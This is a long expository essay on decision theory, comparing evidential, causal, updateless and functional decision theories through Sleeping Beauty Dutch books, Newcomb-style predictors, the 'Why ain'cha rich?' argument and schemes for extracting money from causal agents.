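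If 100 agents adopt this policy, on average one wins and 99 lose. The winner and its copies account for 1,001 of the 1,100 minds in this state, or 91 per cent. Self-indication gives more weight to worlds where the agent's evidence occurs more often, so an agent that uses it thinks that, if its policy is "buy and copy", it has a 91 per cent chance of being in a world where the ticket wins. It therefore values the policy at $91 and prefers it to donating $10. But 100 agents with this policy give charity about $100 in total, when they could have given $1,000.

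The agent plans to make copies because the plan is good news about the lottery, although copying cannot affect the draw. This is not double counting, because the agent counts each donation once. The copies add occasions on which the agent has its present evidence, but only after a win, so by planning to make enough of them it could become as confident of winning as it liked. John's rigged light also adds such occasions, but it adds them equally after heads and tails, so it can only bring the probability of torture back towards 0.5.

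The minimal rule blocks this plan because the agent has its present evidence at least once whether it wins or loses. The probability of winning therefore stays at 0.01, and the ticket is worth $1. An updateless agent also values the ticket at $1, because it uses the probability of winning from before it considered whether it might be a copy.

### A sure loss for Beauty

Briggs uses Sleeping Beauty to show how double counting can lead to a Dutch book. Beauty follows EDT and uses self-indication, so on waking she gives heads a probability of 1/3. A bookmaker offers her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. Each bet includes a 10-cent bonus to make it slightly attractive. The payoffs in dollars are as follows.

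| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +15.20 | −14.90 |
| Bet on Monday | −19.90 | +5.10 |
| Bet on Tuesday | not offered | +5.10 |
| Total | −4.70 | −4.70 |

The Sunday bet is worth 15 cents to her. When she wakes, she expects that if the coin landed tails she will accept on both days, so she values accepting at

(1/3) × (−19.90) + (2/3) × 10.20 ≈ +0.17.

She accepts and loses $4.70 whichever way the coin landed. A causal agent with the same credences values the waking bet at −$3.23, because it counts only one win of $5.10 after tails. An evidential agent who gives heads a probability of 1/2 values it at −$4.85. Both decline the waking bet. An updateless agent plans from the start to take only the Sunday bet.

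Briggs holds that a set of bets counts as a Dutch book only if the agent would accept them knowing exactly how the bookmaker will offer them. Joseph Halpern's earlier scheme against thirders fails this test. Its later bet wins about $10 on tails and loses about $20 on heads. If the bookmaker offers it only on Monday, Beauty can infer the day from the offer, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2 and she declines. If he offers it at every waking, she wins twice after tails and ends with a net gain. She is certain to lose only if the bookmaker misleads her about when he will make the offer. In Briggs's version, Beauty accepts the bets even though she knows the whole arrangement.

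### When an evidential agent can safely update

An evidential agent can sometimes update and still follow the best ex ante policy. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved this in 2022 for agents who use the minimal rule, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* restates their result. A policy is stable if an agent who has adopted it never wants to deviate from it after receiving a piece of evidence, assuming the agent follows it on all other evidence. Every ex ante optimal policy is stable for an evidential agent who uses the minimal rule, and every policy stable for that agent is also stable for a causal agent who is a thirder.

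The converse is false, because an agent can be content with a policy that isn't the best. In one example, a player goes left, goes right or gives up. If she goes left, she faces the same choice again but doesn't remember the earlier one. If she goes right, she chooses between X and Y without knowing whether she went left first. Going left, then right, then choosing X is worth 5. Going right at once and choosing Y is worth 1. Everything else is worth nothing.

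A policy of always going right and choosing Y is worth 1, and she cannot improve it by changing only one of these choices. If she changed Y to X, she would get nothing. If she sometimes went left but still chose Y, she would win less often. But going left or right with equal probability and always choosing X is worth ½ × ½ × 5 = 1.25. An updateless agent finds this policy, which requires changing both choices together, because it compares whole policies.

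*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* identifies two conditions that the guarantee needs. The agents who make the same choice as a given agent must be exactly those who share its evidence, and that agent must care about their payoffs as much as its own. Conitzer's example of the white and black rooms fails the first condition, because Beauty expects to make the same choice even when her evidence differs. John's example of the bright and dim lights also fails it if he is sure he treats them the same way. An agent who doesn't care about its copies' payoffs fails the second condition, and may prefer a bet that is bad for the group.

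An updateless agent doesn't need these conditions, but it does need to find the best policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that this problem is NP-hard, even in some games with only one kind of choice. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that solves every such game in a reasonable time. An agent with limited time might have to settle for a policy that is merely stable.

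### A causal agent who might be inside the prediction

CDT can sometimes support the same policies if the agent changes its beliefs about where it is. Several writers, including Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal, have suggested that an agent in Newcomb's problem might be a simulation that the predictor is running to make the forecast. If so, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real agent's box. An agent who follows CDT and cares about what the real agent receives then has a reason to take one box.

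Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out how far this idea can go. If the agent thinks it equally likely that it is real or simulated, taking one box is better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

With these prizes, the agent should take one box if its credence that it is a simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

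The idea can work for an unreliable predictor too. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. Her forecast is then right 75 per cent of the time overall. An agent who is a halfer has credence 1/4 that she is the simulation, and a thirder has credence 1/3. With either credence, CDT recommends taking only one box, which has an ex ante value of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

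A more complicated case shows what the approach can and cannot guarantee. Dorothea and Theodora are twins in a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora wakes twice, forgets the first waking, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea receives 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Each twin can randomize, and Theodora's probability of cooperating at each waking depends on Dorothea's, p:

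F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can reproduce this dependence exactly by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking. With probability 5/6, Theodora then does what most of the simulations do, and otherwise she does the opposite. There are six simulated Dorotheas for one real one, so as a thirder Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. If she is, cooperating might tip the majority, and the possible benefit of that can outweigh what she would lose by cooperating if she were real.

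Three values of p then satisfy CDT, meaning that Dorothea has no reason to depart from one if she expects to follow it. They are 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88, with ex ante values of about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. CDT therefore permits the best possible policy, which is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, but also the worst, which is to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time.

This happens because Cooper and colleagues require only that no slight shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value. They prove that a causal agent with suitable beliefs accepts exactly the policies that pass this test, provided that predictors' and twins' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's own probabilities. The best policy always passes, but others can too. CDT can therefore justify the best policy to an agent who already expects to follow it, but might not lead the agent to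 it.

The beliefs can also be hard to accept. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea may have to give some credence to being Theodora even though she can see her own shoes. The method also requires that any twin or predictor who randomizes does so independently each time. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for these beliefs works in every case if a slight change in the agent's probabilities can abruptly change how twins or predictors behave. A reasonable rule must allow that the agent might be any exact copy of itself that could exist, and must rule out situations that could not arise.

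CDT already tells John to refuse, so he doesn't need any of this. The simulation argument would help a causal theorist who also wants the million in Newcomb's problem and has no other reason to take one box.

### A loss from a standpoint one has left

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the claim that a sure loss proves Beauty irrational. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, and under EDT she should commit to declining the waking bet. She would pay up to $4.85 to make that commitment. If she cannot bind herself, she decides on waking, using the beliefs she has then. By those beliefs, accepting is worth 17 cents, whether or not she took another bet on Sunday.

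This defence denies that Beauty must evaluate her choice from a point of view she no longer has. By the time she wakes, the coin has landed heads or tails, and no one can win or lose money in the outcome that didn't occur, although an updateless agent still gives that outcome weight. The defence also holds that an agent can sincerely endorse an updating rule but bind itself not to act on it, because under EDT an agent chooses only among the acts still available to it.

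The essay also argues that beliefs don't have to be justified by the bets they lead to. Someone who made only one decision in their life could never be exploited through a series of bets, but would still have reasons to believe one thing rather than another. Christiano allows considerations such as simplicity to guide an agent's initial probabilities, and the essay says it is unclear what principle would allow these but rule out similar reasons for updating.

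Briggs had tried to connect the two subjects without using bets, by measuring the inaccuracy of credences with the Brier score. This score is the square of the difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Briggs finds that expected inaccuracy can be defined in two ways when an agent wakes more than once, and argues that one suits causal theorists and the other evidential theorists. The credence in heads with the lowest expected inaccuracy is 1/3 under the causal definition and 1/2 under the evidential one. On this view, accuracy alone doesn't settle what Beauty should believe, because her decision theory affects how she should measure it. Someone who thinks that beliefs should depend only on evidence will reject this dependence on decision theory too.

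One reader of the essay compares an evidential thirder to someone who makes purple paint by adding red both before and after the blue. The reader argues that Beauty can count her extra waking in her probabilities or in her winnings, but not both. The essay's author replies that this assumes she is aiming for ex ante optimality. She might instead have separate reasons to be a thirder and to follow EDT, and act on both.

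The disagreement is about whether an agent should ever care how its present choice looks from an earlier standpoint. On Sunday, Beauty foresaw exactly what she would believe and do on waking, so she cannot say that waking revealed something her earlier plan had overlooked. A defender of updating can accept this and say that her earlier self should have bound her to the plan if it could.

By the same defence, John should pay unless he had bound himself, before the first light, to refuse. But Isaacs and Levinstein object that he pays for news about a coin he cannot affect, not that his payment looks bad from an earlier standpoint. The essay grants that managing the news in such cases is counterintuitive, but compares it to XOR Blackmail, where it accepts EDT's advice to pay. It defends that advice with the ordinary evidential reply that the letter rules out the combination of refusing and having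 no termites. The case for updating doesn't strengthen this reply.

### How much should an agent stop learning?

An agent that gives up updating has to decide which of its past probabilities to use. If John becomes updateless only after he sees red, his starting probabilities already take the red light into account. Paying still lowers the probability of torture from 0.9 to 0.867, so he pays. To avoid paying, he has to use the probabilities he had before the first light, which raises the question of why he shouldn't go back even further.

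A reader of the essay raises this problem for people in general. An adult might resolve to judge every future choice by the beliefs she has today. But at fifteen she might have made the same resolution about the beliefs she had then, if she had known about the idea, and she could now decide to honour that resolution instead. The author replies that an agent is bound only by commitments it or its predecessors actually made. This reply is open to someone who regards being updateless as a useful commitment, but not to someone who thinks an agent should always act on the best ex ante policy, whether or not it has committed to one.

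In online exchanges in April and May 2026, critics of updating asked whether an evidential agent could at least learn from proofs. In Christiano's example, X is a mathematical statement, but the agent's evidence is an ordinary observation of a calculator. Suppose instead that Y₁ and Y₂ are unrelated mathematical statements, each with an initial probability of 1/2, and let X be the statement that both are true. Half of N copies of an agent try to prove Y₁ and half try to prove Y₂, and each copy succeeds if its statement is true. Any copy that finds a proof can take a bet that wins $2 if X is true and loses $3 if X is false.

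An agent who proves Y₁ now gives X a probability of 1/2, so a single bet is worth −$0.50. But suppose that it expects everyone who proves either statement to choose as it does. All N copies bet if X is true, and only N/2 bet if it is false, so

V(accept) = ½ × N × 2 − ½ × (N/2) × 3 = 0.25N.

It accepts, although before anyone had proved anything the policy of accepting was worth

¼ × N × 2 − ½ × (N/2) × 3 = −0.25N.

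A reply in the same exchanges pointed out that this is essentially Conitzer's Dutch book, with proofs in place of coloured rooms. Measurements of two physical constants could replace the proofs. The agent goes wrong because it treats its choice after proving Y₁ as determining what people do after proving Y₂. If it linked its choice only to the choices of copies who had proved Y₁, it would value accepting at −0.25N and decline.

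The example still creates a difficulty for an agent that avoids double counting by refusing to update. The agent must calculate to find its best policy, and each step of the calculation teaches it something about mathematics. It cannot use the result if it ignores everything it learns this way, but if it uses some of it, it needs a reason to treat the proof of Y₁ differently. The 2026 exchanges did not settle what that reason would be.

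## Do evidential agents end up richer?

Evidential theorists are accused of wasting money on good news. They reply that in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, because it asks why causal agents aren't rich if they are so clever. Weatherson quotes a 2012 version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, which runs roughly as follows.

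1. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem pays more on average than taking both.
2. Anyone can see that this is so.
3. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits everyone who faces the problem to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Wells warns that appealing to averages can assume the conclusion. If an act's average return is its expected payoff given that the agent performs it, then it is the quantity EDT maximizes, and causal theorists never agreed to maximize that. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who take one box end up richer, and the evidential theorist says this is because they choose rationally.

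Lewis's (1981) explanation in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* was instead that the predictor rewards irrationality in advance when she foresees it. He also considered whether a predictor could richly reward choices that EDT condemns, and concluded that this story contradicts itself. Once the predictor has convincingly announced which choice she rewards, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. For example, if she put the million in the box for people she expected to take both boxes, evidential agents would take both.

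### Which people should we compare?

Suppose that 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 90 per cent of each group.

| | 1,000 people who take one box | 1,000 people who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 100 people, $0 each | 900 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

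In the bottom row, taking one box pays more, but in each of the other rows, taking both pays $1,000 more. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version of the causal theorist's reply, causal agents do better both among people who walk into a room with only $1,000 in it and among people who walk into a room with $1,001,000. On this view, it doesn't matter that evidential agents tend to walk into rooms with more money.

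Wells supports the reply with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happened to take one box and everyone else took both, those who took one box would be far richer. But they would be richer because of their eye color, and each would have gained another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

EDT does not make this mistake. It tells an agent who knows her own eye colour to take both boxes, because she learns nothing about the box from her choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know which row of the table she is in. Ahmed therefore thinks we should compare people who have the same information when they choose. Among blue-eyed people who know their eye colour, those who take both boxes do better, but among people who face the predictor without knowing what is in the box, those who take one do better.

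Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, disagrees. He imagines giving a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. Schwarz holds that two people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same, including what is in the box in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed complained that nobody could justify singling out people with the same box contents without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed's own grouping can't be justified without begging the question either.

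Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, makes the dispute more exact through a conversation between Erica, who took one box on a game show, and Chloe, who took both. They consider what an agent would earn on average by facing the same choice many times. Chloe points out that the predictor could make all her forecasts before the first round, so an agent's choices would not improve the series of boxes it met. Let R(B | A) be the average return from doing B in the series that an agent should expect if it does A:

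R(B | A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × u(K, B)

With the figures in the table, Erica compares R(one | one) = $900,000 with R(both | both) = $101,000. Chloe compares the two acts within a single series. In the series that someone who takes one box should expect, taking one yields $900,000 and taking both would have yielded $901,000. In the series that someone who takes both should expect, taking one would have yielded $100,000 and taking both yields $101,000. Chloe concludes that a rational agent is marked by the wealth it creates, not the wealth it has.

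### Betting on baseball

In 2008, Frank Arntzenius tried to use the same kind of argument against EDT. In his example, which Wells sets out in full, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. Before each game, the agent must make exactly one of two bets.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. If told it will win, the agent expects to gain $1 by betting on the Yankees or $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If told it will lose, it expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, and the agent loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius's causal agent always bets on the Yankees and wins an average of 70 cents a game.

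Ahmed and Price answered that this result depends on mixing two points of view. Here is what happens in 1,000 bets on each team.

| | Agent hears "win" | Agent hears "lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bets on the Yankees | 900 bets, +$1 each | 100 bets, −$2 each | +$700 |
| 1,000 bets on the Red Sox | 100 bets, +$2 each | 900 bets, −$1 each | −$700 |

Before the predictor speaks, an evidential agent also expects the Yankees to be the better bet, so EDT does not yet recommend the Red Sox. After the predictor speaks, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and people who back them do $1 better than people who heard the same message and backed the Yankees. At both times, EDT recommends the bet that the agent then expects to do better.

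This resembles the causal theorist's defence in Newcomb's problem, since both divide people into groups and disregard the overall average. The difference is that the agent here has heard the message, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has not seen inside the opaque box. Ahmed can say that only the message affects what the agent can foresee from their evidence. Schwarz replies that Ahmed is then judging theories by their expected payoff conditional on the act, so the argument for EDT assumes EDT.

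Arntzenius's causal agent also needs to have no beliefs about how it will bet. Suppose it hears that it will lose. The Yankees will then win only if it backs the Red Sox. CDT recommends backing the Yankees if they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning, so the agent must be less than one-third confident that it will back them. An agent that knows it follows CDT cannot accept this recommendation and stay that doubtful about backing the Yankees. Its choice is unstable, as in Death in Damascus. Wells shows that if the causal and evidential agents could pay a small fee before the season to silence the predictor, both would pay it and then back the Yankees, so neither would end up richer than the other.

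### Paying not to see a light

Wells therefore looked for a case in which causal decision theory's advice is stable and no predictor decides who gets the good opportunities. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor forecasts this choice and then turns a light on or leaves it off. In two of the four possible cases, she tosses another coin to decide which.

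| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | Coin toss |
| Box contains the bill | Coin toss | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before it chooses. If it would rather choose without looking, it must pay a fee of $2,000.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees that the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the box must contain the cheque, so the agent gains $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the probability of the cheque is 2/3, and its expected gain is (2/3) × 6,000 − (1/3) × 4,000, or about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying. If the light is off, paying gives a 1/3 chance of the cheque and an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, so EDT recommends paying in this case too.

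An evidential agent that looks will therefore pay $3,000 whatever it sees, and lose an average of $2,000. It can foresee this, and before looking it prefers to take the box for free. So it pays the $2,000 fee, then takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000.

Wells considers the objection that the evidential agent would do as well as the causal agent if it could bind itself to look and then take the box for free. He replies that the causal agent cannot bind itself either and still does better, so the inability to bind oneself cannot explain the difference.

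Weatherson reports a different objection, from Ahmed, that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence about what will follow if they look. The evidential agent knows that it will use EDT at the second stage, and the causal agent knows that it will use CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that these agents do not face the same decision problem. But Weatherson thinks that Ahmed's objection would also undermine the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent believes that the opaque box is empty and the evidential agent believes that it is full. If different beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, evidential theorists cannot appeal to the riches of people who take one box.

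An evidential theorist might try to distinguish Newcomb's problem from Wells's case. In Newcomb's problem, both agents can agree about how likely the million is given each act, and they expect different box contents only because they expect to act differently. In Wells's case, they disagree about what would happen if they looked, since one is sure that it would then pay $3,000 and the other is sure that it wouldn't. This distinction makes Ahmed's objection more precise, but a theorist who draws it also concedes that looking is costly for the evidential agent only because of the advice EDT will give it later.

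### Sending signals to a demon

Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's objection by giving the agents the same beliefs at the point where their choices differ. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands, but Demon does not. Chooser then publicly says "Up" or "Down", and Demon guesses how the coin landed. Chooser receives the following utilities.

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
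|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Demon wants to guess correctly. Before the game, he reliably predicts what Chooser would do after heads and after tails. He uses this prediction to interpret the choice he then hears. If he predicted the same choice either way, he learns nothing about the coin and guesses at random. He also guesses at random if Chooser makes a choice he didn't predict for either result.

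After heads, Chooser should say "Up" on any theory, since "Up" yields at least 40 and "Down" yields nothing. The theories differ only after tails. If Demon foresaw "Up", he guesses at random, so "Up" is worth (40 + 28) / 2 = 34 and "Down" is worth (0 + 44) / 2 = 22. If he foresaw "Down", he takes "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails, so "Up" gives Chooser 40 and "Down" gives 44.

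EDT recommends "Down" because a correct prediction then yields 44 instead of 34, while Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up". A Chooser who follows Gallow therefore says "Up" every time, and Demon always has to guess.

| | Average after heads | Average after tails | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser follows EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Chooser follows Gallow | 220 | 34 | 127 |

By the wealth argument's reasoning, EDT now commits Chooser to something foreseeably worse. Ahmed cannot attribute this to a difference in belief, because after tails both Choosers think that they would have said "Up" after heads and that Demon knew it.

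The evidential theorist can still point out that the evidential agent does better after tails, 44 to 34. It does worse only after heads, when both agents say "Up" but only the evidential agent has given Demon a reason to read "Up" as a sign of heads. So EDT does better if we compare agents who have seen the same side of the coin and act differently. But a theorist who defends EDT this way can no longer appeal to overall returns.

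Weatherson doesn't claim that the game supports Gallow's theory, which does worse than EDT in Newcomb's problem. He also shows that changing one payoff can reverse the ranking. If we replace the payoff of 400 with x, Gallow's follower averages (108 + x) / 4, which is below 42 whenever x is less than 60. Yet x doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, the only point at which their advice differs.

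### Prisoners who pay and prisoners who refuse

In Torture, nobody predicts anything, and a fair coin determines whether John's captors will hurt him. Isaacs and Levinstein use the case to build an argument parallel to Ahmed and Price's. Refusing to pay to rig the light has a higher average return than paying, and everyone can see this. Refusing therefore foreseeably does better, so EDT commits John to paying, the foreseeably worse option.

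The figures support them, since payers face torture as often as refusers do and end up $1.09 poorer on average. In Newcomb's problem, most evidential agents at least get rich. In Torture, paying only lowers the ratio of torture to red flashes, and it does so by causing more red flashes.

Isaacs and Levinstein say that there is no good sense in which EDT outperforms CDT here. That is a little too strong if we may compare people who have the same evidence. In the version with one bright and one dim light, 86.7 per cent of payers who see dim red face torture, compared with 90 per cent of refusers who see it. The figures for bright red are the same. An evidential theorist who follows Ahmed's grouping can therefore say that payers do better than refusers both among people who see dim red and among people who see bright red.

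But among prisoners who see red at least once, whether dim or bright, 83.9 per cent of both payers and non-payers face torture. Payers look better in the separate comparisons because more of them see red twice and so are counted in both. Ahmed's grouping saves EDT from the charge of foreseeable loss, but only by treating as an advantage something that does not change how many payers face torture.

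### Selling boxes to causal agents

Causal agents can lose money in such comparisons too. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75 per cent accurate, and the buyer has no chance device whose outcome she cannot predict.

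Someone who buys a box finds money in it only a quarter of the time, for an average result of 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25. EDT recommends buying nothing. A causal agent reasons from its credences about the prediction. Let p₁ and p₂ be its credences that the seller predicted it would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ its credence that she predicted it would buy neither. Then

Pr(money in the first box) = p₀ + p₂

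Pr(money in the second box) = p₀ + p₁.

These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so it buys a box. Once it has, its purchase is evidence about the prediction, and it expects to have lost money.

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only 51 per cent accurate. If she uses $2.02 instead of $3, the causal agent still thinks that one of the boxes is worth buying, and loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that this kind of loss is more serious than missing out on the million. Any theory will do worse than a rival in a problem that simply rewards people for following the rival. But here the causal agent could keep all its money by refusing to buy, and instead it loses some on average to a seller who has good reason to repeat the offer.

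The reply about rooms does not help much. Suppose the seller expects each causal agent to buy one of the boxes, and these agents divide evenly between them. When only the first box contains money, 75 per cent of the buyers choose the second and lose $1, while 25 per cent choose the first and gain $2, for an average of −$0.25. Causal agents therefore do worse than someone who would walk away, even if we compare only people who face the same box contents. A causal theorist can object that this average combines two different acts, and that buying the full box was better than walking away, but the buyer could not tell which box was full.

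Gallow's version of CDT also buys from the seller at an expected loss. If the seller's errors are equally likely to fall on either of the other two predictions, an agent that buys a box learns that it has done $0.25 worse, on average, than if it had walked away. An agent that walks away learns that it has done about $1.63 worse, on average, than if it had bought either box. Gallow's rule therefore recommends buying.

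### A certain loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second stage that guarantees a causal agent loses money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The agent knows on Monday that it would buy a box on Tuesday and, like any onlooker, expects that purchase to lose it $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

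*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online post that its author has since replaced with a revised argument, uses a similar change in the agent's beliefs in Death in Damascus. While deciding, the agent thinks it has an even chance of surviving, so it pays 1 for a bet that yields 3 if it does. Once it has acted, it expects to die and sells the bet back for 0.5, so it loses 0.5 whatever happens. A commenter doubts that the argument extends to every case in which CDT and EDT differ.

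An evidential theorist who accepts Ahmed's reply to Wells should be careful with the Monday offer. On Monday, evidential and causal agents have different beliefs about what they will do on Tuesday, just as Wells's agents do before they look at the light. If this difference in beliefs makes Wells's comparison unfair, the Monday comparison is unfair too. The problem does not arise in the original sale because it has only one stage.

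Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that both theories can change their advice over time without being irrational. CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem changes once the predictor has made her forecast, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the box. But the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

### What a causal theorist can say

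A causal theorist might deny that anyone could predict the buyer. A buyer who can toss a coin that the seller cannot foresee finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes when she sees one. Under CDT, the buyer should then not toss, because tossing would cause the boxes to be empty. They add that a computer program whose source code the seller knows might have no way to be unpredictable.

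Another possibility is to change the theory so that an agent considers several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each act by the distribution on which it does worst. Buying either box then looks bad, so the agent keeps its money. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every distribution.

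Schwarz had already defended a causal agent that is certain to lose money in a 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. An agent and its clone each have a box. Both boxes contain $60 if a fair coin landed heads and are empty if it landed tails. The agent keeps what it finds, but pays $40 if it opens an empty box and another $40 if its clone does. It has also spent $65 on a side bet that pays $140 on tails.

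| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Only the clone opens | −$65 | +$35 | −$15 |
| Only the agent opens | −$5 | +$35 | +$15 |
| Neither opens | −$65 | +$75 | +$5 |

Opening the box pays $10 more on average than leaving it closed, whatever the clone does, so a causal agent opens it. Its clone does the same, and the agent is certain to lose $5. Evidential agents leave their boxes closed and gain an average of $5. Schwarz denies that this makes the causal agent irrational. Its clone was going to open the other box, and it would have lost more by keeping its own closed. With an evidential partner, the causal agent would have gained an average of $15. He thinks the case is another Newcomb problem, in which evidential agents do well because they have evidential partners.

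This defence is weaker against the seller of boxes. The agent with a clone could not have avoided an expected loss by acting differently, but the buyer could have avoided any loss by not buying. To defend his purchase, he has to say that he was right to rely on credences he knew he would abandon as soon as he acted on them.

### Choosing an act and choosing a theory

Average wealth is the right thing to compare when an agent is choosing what kind of agent to be. As Schwarz notes, everyone agrees that someone who could choose their approach to Newcomb's problem before the forecast should choose to take one box.

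It is less clear how these averages bear on an act chosen later. Weatherson argues that they measure which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT and CDT both evaluate an act using only the part of the decision problem still ahead. Changing x can therefore reverse the averages in his game without changing either theory's advice after tails. He concludes that evidential theorists cannot coherently use the wealth argument, though he leaves open whether defenders of theories that evaluate choices differently can. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales also argues that the wealth argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

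Schwarz goes further and says that such arguments always beg the question, because each side needs its own theory to decide who faces the same choice. This is a fair description of the dispute over Newcomb's problem. It fits the sale of boxes less well, because the causal buyers lose money on average whether we group people by their evidence or by what is in the boxes. In Torture, the evidential payers lose money overall but still do better than others with the same evidence. Their defenders can reply by pointing to this, but only if they stop appealing to the overall wealth of people who take one box.

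## What does functional decision theory have to accept in return?

FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and refusing to pay in XOR Blackmail and Torture. The standard version of EDT also recommends taking one box, but it recommends paying in the other two cases. The standard version of CDT recommends refusing to pay, but it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A functional agent reaches this combination by sorting facts by whether they depend on the output of its decision procedure. The predictor's forecast depends on that output because she modelled the procedure. Whether there are termites doesn't depend on it, and neither does the coin that John's captors tossed before he had anything to decide. The agent's choices depend on how it sorts these facts.

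Yudkowsky and Soares work through a less obvious example, the smoking lesion. Their agent, Fiona, follows FDT and can't tell whether she has the lesion. The lesion determines which of two decision procedures she runs, one for agents with a taste for smoking and one for agents without it, but not what either procedure returns. Let p be her credence that she has the lesion, and suppose smoking is worth $1,000 to people who have the taste. If the procedure for agents with the taste returns "smoke", Fiona's chance of cancer stays the same and she expects to gain 1,000p dollars, so she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares would still like philosophers to abandon the case, partly because it needs an agent who doesn't know its own desires.

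### Supposing that a function returns something else

To compare outputs, the agent has to consider some that it will not give. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes the difficulty using a function f and a description of the problem, x. Suppose the best act is b, so f(x) = b. Before it settles on b, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c, where c is another act. But a fixed function can't return c for this input, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal something other than 7336. So the agent has to evaluate what philosophers call a counterpossible, a claim about what would follow from something impossible.

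Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities as if the sentence were true, but they don't know how to define one, so their working version starts from a diagram that already has arrows from the procedure's output to everything that depends on it. Judea Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for these other arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Until someone finds one, FDT's verdict in a disputed case depends on who draws the diagram.

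Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* presents objections from his referee report on a paper defending FDT, which a philosophy journal had rejected. One is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime go on to derive a contradiction. Likewise, if the agent's procedure actually returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Schwarz adds that the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, so its revised credences violate the laws of probability. He also asks whether a procedure that returned something else in this problem would return something else in other problems too. If so, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

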